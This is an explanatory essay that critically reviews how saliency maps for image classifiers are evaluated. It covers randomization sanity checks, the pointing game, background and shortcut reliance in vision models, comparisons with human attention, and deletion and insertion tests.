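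Guided backpropagation computes the input gradient but, as it works backwards through the network, discards negative gradients at each rectifier, a unit that passes positive values on and turns negative values into zero. This makes the map much cleaner than an ordinary gradient map. Guided backpropagation failed, and so did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a guided backpropagation map by a Grad-CAM map.

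Adebayo and colleagues computed a guided backpropagation map for a network trained to estimate a child's age from an X-ray of the bones, and another for a network with random weights. The two maps were virtually indistinguishable. A radiologist who found the first map convincing would have had the same reason to trust the second, even though random weights contain no information about bones.

The verdicts depend partly on how one measures similarity. When the comparison kept plus and minus signs, the rank correlation between old and new integrated gradients maps fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. When it used only absolute values, the maps still looked much alike. Grad-CAM passed overall, but by structural similarity, which compares small patches of two images, its maps stayed about as close to the originals as those of the two methods that failed.

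Gradient × input gives these results because it multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's value, so the picture becomes part of the map. Adebayo and colleagues kept the image fixed and multiplied it by random numbers instead of real gradients, and the structure of the image still dominated the result, especially when much of the image was black. The background of an MNIST digit has the value zero, so the product there is zero whatever the gradient is, and the map can only peak on the digit. In the terms used above, b is practically 1 for such images, and a random gradient would get a nearly perfect score in a pointing game.

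### Why edges show up in the maps

Even the plain gradient of an untrained network can pick out edges in an image. Adebayo and colleagues show this with a network that slides a single filter over the image, sets negative responses to zero with a rectifier, and adds up the rest to give the score. Each pixel contributes to several neighbouring filter responses, so the gradient at that pixel is the sum of the filter weights that multiply it at positions where the response is positive.

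A made-up row of six pixels shows what follows from this. Let the pixel values be 1, 1, 1, 5, 5, 5, with an edge in the middle, and let the filter compute 3 times each pixel minus the next one. The responses are positive wherever both pixels are equal. At the edge, the response is 3 × 1 − 5 = −2, so the rectifier blocks it. If the flat areas continue on both sides, the gradients are

2, 2, −1, 3, 2, 2

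Every pixel in a flat area has the same gradient, 3 − 1 = 2, whether it is dark or bright. Only the two pixels at the edge differ. The filter's weights were arbitrary, so the map shows an edge even though the network has learned nothing. Adebayo and colleagues suggest that something similar may happen in networks with many layers, but they prove it only for this simple network.

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, prove that a guided backpropagation map can approximately reproduce the input image, whichever label it is meant to explain. Their proof applies to a network with random weights, one convolutional layer and enough filters.

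In such a network, the score for a label is a weighted sum of filter responses. For any patch of the image, about half of the random filters give a positive response and get past the rectifier. These filters tend to resemble the patch. For instance, if the patch consists of two pixels with values 1 and 0, every filter that responds to it has a positive first weight, while its second weight is equally likely to be positive or negative. Averaging many such filters cancels out the second weight and leaves something proportional to the patch.

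The plain gradient doesn't produce this average. It multiplies each filter by its output weight, which is as often negative as positive, so the contributions cancel and leave noise. Guided backpropagation discards the filters with negative weights, and the rest add up to a copy of the patch. Doing this for every patch reproduces the picture.

Nie and colleagues' proof covers random networks, and for trained networks they offer an approximate argument and experiments. Trained filters respond mainly to certain patterns, such as edges in the early layers, so guided backpropagation drops patches without those patterns and recovers only part of the image. Which part it recovers hardly depends on the label. When Nie and colleagues kept the trained convolutional layers of VGG-16 and randomized the final layers, which combine the detected patterns into labels, the map stayed almost the same.

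They also altered a photograph of a panda very slightly so that VGG-16 labelled it "busby", a tall fur hat. The plain gradient map changed a lot, but the guided backpropagation map barely changed, so it did not help explain why the label had switched. Over 10,000 ImageNet photographs, computing the map for a different label changed the plain gradient map much more, on average, than the guided backpropagation map.

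Yet guided backpropagation beats the plain gradient in the pointing game. In the figures that Cooper and colleagues take from earlier work, it scores 77.2% on VOC07 against 72.3% for the gradient, and 42.1% on COCO against 35.0%. A higher b for guided backpropagation would explain this, since its map is a partial copy of the picture and is bright where the picture has detail. But noise could also explain it, because the single highest pixel in a noisy gradient map may be a poor guide even to a correct gradient. A method can also score well and pass the randomization tests. Grad-CAM scored 90.4% on VOC07, and Adebayo and colleagues judged that it passed.

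### Do the randomization tests prove too much?

Critics accept that a map can explain a model only if it depends on that model, but they disagree about what it means when the model changes and the map stays the same.

In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), Yona and Greenfeld argue that the choice of images biased the results. An MNIST picture contains only one digit, so a trained network has to use the digit, and a random network may well respond most to it too. Correct maps of the two networks would then look alike, and their similarity wouldn't count against the method. Yona and Greenfeld suspect a milder form of this problem with ImageNet, where a single object often sits in the middle of the picture.

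So they built tasks in which the trained network has to ignore much of the image. For one task, they paired small photographs, one from each of two groups of five categories. The correct label was always the category from the first group, so a picture of an espresso next to a baboon was labeled "espresso". A network fine-tuned on these pairs reached an accuracy of about 77%. In the examples they show, both guided backpropagation and the plain gradient passed the test by marking only the espresso for the fine-tuned network but both halves for a random network.

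This makes it harder to say that guided backpropagation is independent of the model. But it is consistent with Nie and colleagues' claim that the trained weights determine which patches of the image reach the map. Fine-tuning could stop the filters from responding to baboons, and the baboon would then disappear from the map. The method could still give nearly the same map for two different labels from the same network. On this reading, guided backpropagation can show what a network has learned to filter out but is a poor guide to why it chose one label over another. Yona and Greenfeld compared networks, so their experiment doesn't settle whether the method explains the choice of label. They conclude more generally that a carefully designed randomization test may be too easy to pass to help much in choosing between methods.

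In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) object to using the randomization tests to rank methods. They found that guided backpropagation and several forms of layer-wise relevance propagation did worse than the gradient methods when the model's weights were randomized. The same methods did clearly better than the gradient methods when the researchers covered parts of the image and measured the effect on the classifier's output. They offer two explanations for the conflicting results.

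One is that noise does well on the randomization test. Structural similarity includes a factor that depends on the covariance of two maps, meaning how far they vary together from pixel to pixel:

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

Here σ_AB is the covariance of maps A and B within a small patch, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a small constant. If the maps are unrelated, σ_AB is zero and the factor is close to zero. A method that ignored the network and output fresh random noise every time would therefore get an almost perfect result. When Adebayo and colleagues calibrated their test, they found that two maps of pure random noise had a structural similarity of about 0.0002. Gradient maps are noisy too, so some of their success may be due to the noise and not to the network.

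The other explanation is that a faithful map should sometimes stay partly the same after randomization. If a network's lower layers don't respond to a smooth patch of lake, the upper layers can't depend on it, so a correct map will leave the lake dark whether or not the upper layers are randomized. Binder and colleagues saw this when they kept the first 12 layers of VGG-16 and randomized the rest. The lake, the grass and areas of skin remained unimportant throughout.

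Many newer networks also have skip connections, which carry a signal past a layer unchanged, so randomizing that layer leaves part of the signal intact. When Binder and colleagues randomized single layers of ResNet-34, the network's scores for the 1,000 labels were still clearly correlated with its original scores. A faithful map should therefore change less.

These objections do more to weaken the ranking of methods than to defend guided backpropagation. The argument about the lake only works if some lower layers keep their learned weights, but in the X-ray example all the weights were random and the map still looked the same. Noise may explain why the plain gradient does so well, but not why guided backpropagation does so badly. Yona and Greenfeld would have a better defence for the X-ray example, which is that a random network might respond to the same bones. But a doctor still couldn't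 tell from the map whether the network had learned anything about age.

The tests remained in use after these criticisms. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applied both to networks that locate and name objects. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM as "essentially edge detectors". It also discusses SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient maps of several noisy copies of an image. SmoothGrad passes the test, but its map of a randomized network looks like the output of a noisy edge detector rather than pure noise.

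*Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) still uses the procedure of Adebayo and colleagues to support a new method, HiT, a vision transformer that produces its own saliency maps. The maps changed considerably when the weights were random, and the paper takes this as a sign that they show what the model sees. The result rules out a map that ignores the weights. But random noise would also have passed, so the test can't establish that the marked regions are the right ones. Likewise, in the pointing game, a low b would not be evidence of a high a.

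### Tuning a method on its score

Researchers use the localization score to design methods as well as to grade finished ones. They try several versions of a method and keep the one that scores best, which gives them many chances to raise b without noticing.

Suppose a method has a = 0.5 and b = 0.70, and the classifier has q = 0.80, so the formula gives a score of 0.75. If a change makes the method more faithful, raising a by 0.1, the score rises to 0.76. If a change instead makes the method better at landing on objects when it misses the influential point, raising b by 0.1, the score rises to 0.80. A researcher who compared the two versions by their scores would choose the second, because here a gain in b raises the score five times as much as the same gain in a. On harder images with b = 0.28, the two changes would raise the score by about the same amount.

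Zhang and colleagues made several choices of this kind. For each network, they used a held-out set of images to pick the layer from which to take their maps. They blurred the maps of three competing methods because this slightly improved the scores. For the input gradient, they took the largest of the three colour values at each pixel, noting that the average would do worse. These choices suited their goal of producing maps that locate objects. Blurring a gradient map favours areas where many pixels have high values over a single bright pixel, and such areas are more likely to be on an object. But blurring doesn't make the map show more accurately what the network uses.

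Some changes might improve both a map's score and its faithfulness to the model. When Zhang and colleagues added their contrastive step to an older method called deconvolution, accuracy on the difficult VOC07 images rose from 49.4% to 67.7%. According to Nie and colleagues, deconvolution also partly reconstructs the image in networks like these, and its maps hardly depend on the label. The contrastive step subtracts the map for "not a dog" from the map for "dog", which removes what they have in common. The resulting map may therefore be more faithful as well as better at finding dogs, but the higher score doesn't show whether it is more faithful.

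Cooper and colleagues, who call the pointing game flawed, used it in the same way. Their method covers parts of the image, which they tried filling with the average colour of the whole dataset, a blur, and the average colour of the covered area. They preferred the last, which did about 1% better in the pointing game. Yet they warn against "biasing the development of saliency methods to confirm our assumptions". The gain is small, and the choice could be right for other reasons, but their own argument implies that the pointing game can't show that it is right.

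None of these papers measures how far methods have shifted towards finding objects over the years, which would require tracking a and b separately across many published methods. But the incentive to find objects is clear enough, and it extends to publication. Cooper and colleagues include the pointing game because it is a standard comparison, and Petsiuk and colleagues include it for completeness, even though they argue that it can't show whether a map is correct. Researchers publishing a new method that faithfully marked roads and microwaves would have to explain its poor score on this test.

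## Does a well-trained model use the regions people would mark?

People who use localization scores usually concede that a classifier could rely on something unexpected, but argue that a good classifier seldom does. Cooper and colleagues, for example, accept the pointing game as a proxy for "a well trained model". Petsiuk and colleagues instead require that the classifier "learns to rely on objects". That condition is safe but not very useful, because anyone who knew it was met would already know what they wanted to learn from the map. Good training would be a more useful condition, since developers can measure accuracy without knowing what the classifier relies on. But good training would have to lead to reliance on objects, and Cooper and colleagues doubt that even perfect accuracy guarantees this.

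In *Ablation Path Saliency*, Sagemüller and Verdier (2022) take the high scores of several attribution methods in the pointing game as a sign that the classifier bases its decisions largely on features of the real objects. This argument works only if the maps are faithful, since a method can also score well by finding objects without relying on the classifier.

Sagemüller and Verdier are cautious about the pointing game in other respects. They say the misses may be the most informative cases, because a miss can reveal that the classifier used the background. Their own method fades an image into a blurred copy part by part, keeping the parts that preserve the label for as long as possible. On 1,000 COCO images it scored 49.3%, against 57.1% for Grad-CAM. They suggest that the gap may not be a deficiency, since a method that is more sensitive to erratic behaviour in the classifier would also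 miss more often, but the pointing game can't show whether they are right.

### Three meanings of "well-trained"

Someone who calls a classifier well trained could mean any of the following:

1. It is accurate on test images of the same kind as its training images.
2. It stays accurate when the backgrounds change.
3. It relies on the same evidence as people.

The network that relies on the tennis ball will do well on test photographs from the same collection as its training photographs, so it is well trained in the first sense. It will fail once someone photographs the dogs without the ball. Another network might recognise pomeranians by the texture of their fur. It would still work on new backgrounds, but if people recognise them by the face, it would be using different evidence.

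When the human-marked region is an outline of the whole dog, the pointing game counts a hit on the fur the same as a hit on the face. So for boxes and outlines, the defence requires only part of the third meaning. The most influential evidence must lie somewhere on the object, and must do so in nearly every image if some of the competing methods are good at hitting objects by other means. For clicks and gaze, which come closer to recording the evidence people use, the defence requires the full third meaning. But developers normally report test accuracy, which establishes only the first meaning.

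### Taking the background away

The defence is strongest when the model has little to use except the object. Cooper and colleagues trained a small network on MNIST's handwritten digits to 97% accuracy. They chose MNIST partly because they expected it to have no spurious correlations, so that a well-trained network would have to rely on the digits. Their maps looked sensible. For a picture of a 0, the map for "zero" covered the whole ring, the map for "nine" marked the upper curve and the map for "six" marked the left side.

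Even here, some of the evidence could lie outside the digit. A 3 differs from an 8 by the gaps on its left, so a network might rely on those gaps being empty. The method of Cooper and colleagues would have trouble showing this, because filling a completely blank patch with its average colour doesn't change it. The maps are therefore tidy partly because of the method.

Photographs offer a classifier much more to use. *Noise or Signal* (2020) tested classifiers on ImageNet-9, a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes, and found that they could often name the class from the background alone. It also measured how much they depend on having the right background, by cutting objects out and pasting them into other scenes:

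background gap = accuracy on backgrounds from the same class − accuracy on backgrounds from random classes

Cutting and pasting damages a picture, but both sets contain pasted objects, so the damage should largely cancel out. A classifier that used only the object would have a gap of about zero.

In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) extended this design to 35 models, including convolutional networks, vision transformers and vision-language models. They removed the objects from 1,137 ImageNet photographs, used software to fill in the holes, and pasted in objects from 918 classes. They judged how well an object suited a background using the final layers of ten trained classifiers. Each layer holds a list of weights for every label, and two labels with similar weights count as close. If a scene originally showed a bird, another bird is a close match and a television is a distant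 one.

| What the model saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Object on a black, white or noise background | About 12 to 16 points lower than on the original photograph |
| Background with the object removed | 13.3% on average for six representative models |
| Object on the least related backgrounds | About 9 to 19 points lower than on the most related ones |

The first row supports the defence, and Bersch and colleagues conclude that the models rely primarily on the object. The second row supports it less, because accuracy with the object removed was well above the 0.1% expected from random guessing among ImageNet's 1,000 labels. The background therefore carries a good deal of information about the label. About a quarter of the wrong answers were also among the 25 labels closest to the correct one, more than random guessing would produce. Some of this could come from traces of the object that the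 filling-in left behind, such as a shadow. But such traces are unlikely to explain the third row, where the object was present and the models still did worse in an unsuitable scene. The decline persisted after Bersch and colleagues controlled for the object's size and position and for visible seams around its edge.

These figures don't translate directly into q, the share of images whose most influential point lies inside the human-marked region. Suppose a classifier stops answering "pomeranian" when the lawn is removed. Covering the dog's face might lower the class score even more, and then the most influential point would still be on the dog. A drop of 12 to 16 points is therefore compatible with a high q. But a faithful map of that image should put some importance on the lawn, and scores that use the whole map, such as the share of saliency inside the region, would penalise it for that.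 The defence is therefore more convincing for the pointing game than for these scores.

The effect of the background also varied with the scene. As the object became less suited to the scene, accuracy fell on most backgrounds but rose on some. It fell more often on natural scenes and rose more often on rooms, streets and other human surroundings. Bersch and colleagues suggest that natural scenes look more alike and so create stronger expectations. An average over a whole dataset can therefore hide classes for which the background matters a great deal.

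They also examined how one vision transformer, ViT-B/16, combines its patches into a final answer. Using 75,000 of the pasted pictures, they worked out which label each patch favoured. In some pictures that the network got wrong, many patches favoured the correct label. A simple rule that used the patches to re-rank the labels raised accuracy by up to 5.7 percentage points, but they measured this gain on the same pictures they used to develop the rule. A saliency map built from patch activity could therefore be bright on the object even when the network's answer came from somewhere else.

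Bersch and colleagues (2026) tested several models, including ResNet-50, ConvNeXt and the vision-language model CLIP, which all date from 2022 or earlier. CLIP learned from captions as well as pictures, but its accuracy still fell as the background became less suitable. Training on language is therefore unlikely to remove the problem by itself, though this result doesn't show how strongly the newest vision-language models depend on backgrounds.

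### Accurate for reasons people wouldn't recognise

In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) looked for evidence that people could not recognise at all, unlike a background, which people can see and name. They used CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel images in ten categories. For each image, they masked pixels one at a time, each time choosing the pixel whose removal reduced the network's confidence least, and kept the smallest set that still gave a confidence of at least 99%.

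On average, these sets held fewer than 5% of an image's 1,024 pixels, or about 50. To a person they look like scattered dots. Yet when Carter and colleagues kept only the top 5% of pixels in every test image, the networks classified the images as accurately as before. Their average confidence even rose by 0.012 to 0.035, depending on the architecture.

The experiment shows that a few pixels are enough to produce the answer, but not that the answer depends on them. A full photograph may contain many such sets of pixels, perhaps including the dog's face, and removing any one set might leave the label unchanged. The sparse images are also unlike anything the networks saw in training, so Carter and colleagues trained new networks on sparse images alone. These did almost as well on sparse test images as ordinary networks do on full ones, so the pixels carry information about the label. However,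 the original network selected the pixels, so their arrangement could pass on its prediction to the new network.

Another of their results is more direct evidence against the idea that good training leads to one set of features. They took the 5% of pixels from which one network classified images with 94.8% accuracy and gave them to a second network with the same architecture and training data. The second network got only 25.8% right, where guessing would get 10%. Yet the two networks were about equally well trained, and an annotator would mark the same region for both.

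The effect of such evidence on a localization score would depend on where the evidence lies. If the dots fell on the dog, a faithful map would score a hit, even though nobody could recognise a dog from them. In ImageNet photographs, the sufficient pixels were often at the image border, which is usually outside the box around a centred object. A faithful map would then score a miss, and nobody could predict this from the classifier's high accuracy.

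In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) examined systems that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays. The systems appeared accurate but failed when tested in new hospitals, because they relied on spurious features of the X-rays instead of signs of disease. According to *Image Embeddings Extracted from CNNs Outperform Other Transfer Learning Approaches*, these features included left and right markers, written annotations and the borders of the image. The way developers had assembled the training data made such features good predictors of the diagnosis. These systems were well trained in the first sense, but a radiologist's outline of the diseased lung would have been a poor guide to what they used.

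DeGrave and colleagues warn that testing a system in another hospital isn't enough to expose the problem, since a shortcut may work there too. A system can therefore pass a test of the second kind, in which the surroundings change, and still rely on the wrong thing. Likewise, a photograph classifier that does well on a few new backgrounds may still be using a shortcut that happens to work on those backgrounds.

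Some shortcuts have no location in an image. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* tested four collections of COVID-19 X-rays with classifiers certified to detect particular kinds of shortcut. Positive and negative images differed in sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, which computer scientists assembled, but not in the other three collections, which medical professionals curated. A network trained on COVIDx could use the contrast of the whole image, but a saliency map would still highlight particular regions. If those regions were the lungs, the map would match the radiologist's outline and mislead viewers about what the network used.

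### Comparing networks with people directly

*Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans* (Fel, Felipe and colleagues, 2022) is the most extensive comparison of the features that people and networks use. It covers 84 networks, tested on ImageNet photographs. The human maps come from ClickMe, a game in which the parts of a photograph that one player clicks on appear on a blank canvas until a partner can name the object. A pixel's importance in these maps is the probability that players clicked on it.

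Fel and colleagues computed an input-gradient map for every network and image, and measured its rank correlation with the human map. To find out how high a correlation one could reasonably expect, they split the players into two random halves 1,000 times and compared the halves' maps. The average correlation was 0.66. They divided each network's result by this figure:

alignment = correlation between network and people / 0.66

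A network that agreed with people as well as the two halves agreed with each other would score 100%. The best of the 84, DenseNet121, scored 38%, or a correlation of about 0.25. ConvNext was the most accurate network, with 85.8% on ImageNet, but its alignment was only 22%. That was no better than the alignment of BagNet33, which classifies pictures from small patches and was 63% accurate. Among networks more accurate than DenseNet121, alignment tended to fall as accuracy rose.

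They also averaged all the ClickMe maps into one, which is brightest near the middle, and compared it with each individual map. Like the centre baseline, this average map doesn't depend on what is in the picture. Only 42 of the 84 networks scored higher than it did.

If these results mean what they appear to, the third version of the defence is wrong, and better training in the first sense was making matters worse. Fel and colleagues suggest that the more accurate networks may exploit shortcuts in ImageNet, though they also mention that the networks may have become better than people at the task.

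A network may have influenced the human maps from ClickMe. The partner that had to name the object was VGG16, so players may have learned to click on whatever helped it. But Fel and colleagues found a similar pattern on 200 images from Clicktionary, a version of the game in which both players are people.

A more serious problem is that the comparison is circular. Fel and colleagues inferred what the networks use from input gradients, which are themselves an attribution method. They chose gradients because the method works for every network and has no settings to adjust. But a low correlation could mean that the network uses different features from people, or that the gradient map doesn't show accurately what the network uses. Gradient maps are noisy, while a map averaged over many players is smooth, so a smooth blob in the middle has an advantage over a noisy map that is right on average.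 If newer designs produce noisier gradients, that could also explain the decline among the more accurate networks.

Morrison, Mehra and Perer, in *Shared Interest...Sometimes*, show how much the choice of method can matter. They compared maps from four networks with human attention masks for 100 ImageNet photographs, once using Grad-CAM and once using XRAI, which scores whole regions of the picture. The table gives the average intersection over union.

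| Network | Type | Grad-CAM | XRAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swin | Vision transformer | 0.264 | 0.079 |
| CaiT | Vision transformer | 0.101 | 0.082 |
| ResNet-101 | Convolutional | 0.216 | 0.197 |
| EfficientNet B6 | Convolutional | 0.189 | 0.221 |

Of the four networks, Swin agrees with people best under Grad-CAM and least under XRAI. The networks and the human masks were the same for both methods, so at least one method must be giving a misleading picture of which network is most like people. Morrison and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks align better with people under XRAI and that transformers do under Grad-CAM. Their figures support the second conclusion only for Swin, since CaiT, the other transformer, has the lowest Grad-CAM score.

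The same difficulty appears when the classifier changes but the human-marked regions stay fixed. Petsiuk and colleagues list pointing-game scores for VGG16 and ResNet50, and describe ResNet50 as the better classifier. All the scores except those for RISE, their own method, come from earlier work.

| Pointing-game accuracy (%) | VOC07, VGG16 | VOC07, ResNet50 | COCO, VGG16 | COCO, ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
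| Input gradient | 76.0 | 65.8 | 37.1 | 30.4 |
| Deconvolution | 75.5 | 73.0 | 38.6 | 38.2 |
| Excitation backprop | 76.9 | 80.9 | 39.5 | 46.8 |
| Contrastive excitation backprop | 80.0 | 89.2 | 49.6 | 57.4 |
| RISE | 87.3 | 88.9 | 50.7 | 55.6 |

On VOC07, the input gradient scores 10.2 points lower with ResNet50 than with VGG16, the weaker classifier, while contrastive excitation backprop scores 9.2 points higher. Someone who used only the gradient would conclude that ResNet50 relies on objects less than VGG16 does, the opposite of what they would conclude from the contrastive method alone.

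The simplified model of the pointing game shows why both can't be right. Its score is b + a(q − b), where a is the chance that a method finds the most influential point and b is the chance that it lands on the object otherwise. If a and b stayed the same when the classifier changed, no method's score could move in the opposite direction to q. Since the methods' scores moved in opposite directions, a or b must have changed for at least one of them. The change in score therefore can't be used to measure the change in q. It may instead reflect how well each method works on ResNet50, which has skip connections that VGG16 lacks.

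*Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models* (2026) compared where people look in a picture with four models' attention weights, which set how much each part of the picture contributes to the next step of the computation. Each model had an encoder that processes the picture and a decoder that produces words. Models whose decoder was an LSTM, an older design that processes words one after another, reached 81% to 89% of the human upper bound. Models with a transformer decoder, the design behind current language models, reached only 47% to 74%.

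These percentages are much higher than Fel and colleagues' 38%, but the two studies used different human data and different kinds of map, so the gap doesn't show that models have become more like people. The LSTM's maps were diffuse and hardly changed with the task, while the transformer's were sharper and changed more. A diffuse map could score well by matching people's general habits, such as looking near the middle, so the LSTM's lead doesn't show that it uses the picture as people do.

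### Evidence that doesn't depend on a map of the network

Several of the findings above avoid the circularity because they don't depend on a saliency map being accurate. The researchers changed the image and recorded what the network did. *Noise or Signal* changed the backgrounds, as did Bersch and colleagues. Carter and colleagues masked pixels. They needed a search to decide which ones to mask, but they then confirmed the result by running the network on the pixels that remained.

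The evidence in the X-ray case comes only partly from explanation techniques. DeGrave and colleagues used these techniques to identify the shortcuts, and *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19* adds that they also used generative adversarial networks, which can produce altered versions of an image. They also observed that the systems failed in new hospitals. Observing this requires no explanation technique, but the failure alone doesn't identify the shortcut.

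Fel and colleagues also ran an experiment that doesn't use gradients. In 200 photographs, they revealed between 1% and 100% of the pixels that the Clicktionary maps marked as important and filled the rest with noise. They gave 199 people 550 milliseconds to decide whether each picture showed an animal. The networks received the same pictures, and their answer counted as "animal" if their top label was a kind of animal. They then plotted how quickly accuracy rose for people and for networks as more of the picture became visible.

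More accurate networks again resembled people less. BagNet33, which is 63% accurate on ImageNet, matched people most closely. A standard vision transformer needed more of the human-chosen features than people did to perform comparably. These results independently support the conclusion from the gradient maps, but they aren't decisive. A network may do badly on a half-hidden animal because it normally relies on other parts of the picture, or because it wasn't trained on images of animals surrounded by noise. People probably cope better with the noise, whatever features they use.

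Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Human Attention-Guided Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Computer Vision Models*, treated human attention maps as if they were saliency maps of the network and tested how faithful they were. They used perturbation tests, which hide or reveal parts of the picture in the order a map ranks them and record how the network's output changes. If a network uses what people look at, hiding those parts first should quickly lower its confidence.

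Liu and colleagues found that maps of where people looked were less faithful to the behaviour of two image classifiers than Grad-CAM maps, which are computed from the networks themselves. The networks, ResNet-50 and Xception, were well trained by the usual standard, classifying the study's 144 ImageNet photographs with accuracies of about 91% and 89%. The human maps were more faithful when people were explaining a label than when they were just naming the object, perhaps because someone giving an explanation looks at more of the relevant features.

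The result was different for object detectors, which draw a box around each object as well as naming it. Liu and colleagues trained two of them, Yolo-v5s and Faster-RCNN, on about 69,000 photographs of road scenes, and recorded people's eye movements while they searched similar scenes for vehicles. In most comparisons, the human maps were more faithful than the maps from the attribution methods, even though the participants knew nothing about how the detectors worked. The exception was Faster-RCNN on the test that hides parts of the picture, where two of the attribution methods seemed to do better. Liu and colleagues consider that score unreliable because the maps for this detector were so fragmented.

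This is the best evidence for the defence, but it has two possible explanations. The detectors may use much the same information as people, or the attribution methods may work so poorly on detectors that even a rough guess about where the cars are beats them. Liu and colleagues believe both are true.

They then built an attribution method with eight adjustable parameters and tuned it to produce maps like the human ones. If a network uses what people look at, this tuning should also make the maps more faithful. It generally did for the detectors, but for the image classifiers the maps became more plausible and, in most cases, slightly less faithful. Faithfulness may have improved for the detectors partly because the tuned method also smooths its maps, which would help with fragmented maps whether or not people and detectors use the same features. Within the untuned methods, plausibility and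 faithfulness were only weakly correlated across images. The correlation was 0.18 for Yolo-v5s and 0.09 for Faster-RCNN in the test that reveals parts of the picture, and it was not significant in the test that hides them.

The difference between detectors and classifiers makes sense given how they learn. A detector learns to reproduce boxes that people have drawn, so its training directly rewards attention to where the object is. An image classifier learns only from labels, so if the road helps it answer "car", nothing in its training discourages it from using the road.

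## Do tests without human labels rank the maps differently?

Perturbation tests hide or reveal parts of the input in the order a map ranks them, so they check the map against the model and need no human-marked region. Cooper and colleagues ran two such tests, deletion and insertion, on the same nine attribution methods they list for the pointing game. Readers can use their tables to check whether the perturbation tests and the pointing game favour the same methods.

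### Deletion and insertion

Petsiuk and colleagues proposed both tests in 2018 to accompany their own method, RISE. Deletion works as follows:

1. Compute the map for a label and rank the pixels from most to least important.
2. Record the probability the classifier gives that label for the intact picture.
3. Set the highest-ranked pixels to a constant value and record the probability again. Cooper and colleagues remove 1% of the pixels at each step.
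4. Repeat until none of the original pixels remain.
5. Plot the probability against the share of pixels removed and measure the area under the curve.

If the map ranks the pixels that matter highly, deleting them first makes the probability drop early, and the area under the curve is small. Insertion starts from a blurred copy of the picture and restores the sharp pixels, most important first, so a good map gives a large area.

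Petsiuk and colleagues tested maps without human labels so that a map would not be penalised for marking the road in a picture of a car when the classifier does use the road. They considered this kind of test fairer and truer to the classifier, and it also saves the work of annotation.

They chose a different fill for each test because hiding pixels can add sharp edges to the picture. If pixels appear on a plain canvas and the revealed area happens to be oval, the classifier may label the image "balloon". This happens less on a blurred canvas, which has no sharp edges. Blurring doesn't work for deletion, because a good classifier can usually infer what a small blurred patch contains from its surroundings.

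The two tests can disagree even if the filling causes no trouble. Suppose a picture has four equal parts: the dog's face, the tennis ball, the lawn and the sky. One network gives "pomeranian" a probability of 0.9 if either the face or the ball is visible, and 0.1 otherwise. Another gives it 0.9 only if both are visible. Map A ranks the parts face, ball, lawn, sky, which is right for both networks, while Map B puts the ball last.

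| | Deletion, map A | Deletion, map B | Insertion, map A | Insertion, map B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face or ball is enough | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Face and ball both needed | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 |

When either the face or the ball is enough for the network, insertion doesn't distinguish the maps, because revealing the face already raises the probability to 0.9. Deletion does, because the probability stays high until the ball is hidden too. When the network needs both parts, hiding the face alone lowers the probability, so only insertion shows the error in map B.

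In 2018, Petsiuk and colleagues compared four methods on ImageNet, and the deletion and insertion tests gave the same ranking for both ResNet50 and VGG16. RISE came first, followed by LIME, Grad-CAM and a sliding grey square. LIME fits a simple linear model to the network's outputs on altered copies of the picture. With ResNet50, RISE had a deletion area of 0.108 and an insertion area of 0.727, against 0.123 and 0.677 for Grad-CAM.

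Petsiuk and colleagues add that the values are better for ResNet50, the stronger classifier, but this is true only of insertion. RISE's deletion area is worse for ResNet50 than for VGG16 (0.108 against 0.098). A network that is more confident overall tends to have larger areas in both tests, so the areas are useful for comparing maps of the same network, but not for comparing different networks.

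### Nine methods on COCO

Cooper and colleagues compared more methods, all with a ResNet50. Their own method, HiPe (hierarchical perturbation), covers large regions first, then smaller ones inside the regions that mattered. Extremal perturbation searches for the mask that most changes the label's score. RISE covers the picture with thousands of random masks and gives each pixel the average score from the masks that left it visible.

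| COCO | Pointing game (%) | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive excitation backprop | 58.5 | 0.66 | 0.39 |
| Grad-CAM | 57.3 | 0.67 | 0.41 |
| Extremal perturbation | 55.7 | 0.63 | 0.45 |
| RISE | 55.6 | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| HiPe | 54.6 | 0.68 | 0.43 |
| Excitation backprop | 49.6 | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| Guided backpropagation | 42.1 | 0.66 | 0.39 |
| Input gradient | 35.0 | 0.62 | 0.46 |
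| Deconvolution | 30.0 | 0.62 | 0.39 |

Guided backpropagation trails contrastive excitation backprop by 16.4 points in the pointing game, but the two tie on both insertion and deletion. They also tie on both tests on VOC07, where the pointing game gap is 13.4 points. Deconvolution comes last in the pointing game but ties for second on deletion.

Cooper and colleagues don't calculate how well the rankings agree, but their tables have enough data to compute a rank correlation. In the correlations below, tied methods share their average rank and a lower deletion area counts as better, so 1 means that two tests rank the methods identically.

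| Rank correlation | COCO | VOC07 |
|---|---|---|
| Pointing game and insertion | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Pointing game and deletion | −0.08 | 0.29 |
| Insertion and deletion | −0.14 | 0.33 |

On COCO, the pointing game agrees moderately with insertion and not at all with deletion. Insertion and deletion don't agree with each other either, so if disagreement with deletion were enough to discredit the pointing game, it would discredit insertion too. The moderate agreement with insertion doesn't show that the pointing game is valid, since insertion may also have faults.

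These correlations are also fragile. With nine methods, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.7 before chance is unlikely to explain it, and none of the six does. Many of the methods' scores differ only slightly, and all nine deletion areas lie between 0.38 and 0.46. Leaving out just excitation backprop changes the correlation between insertion and deletion on COCO from −0.14 to 0.12.

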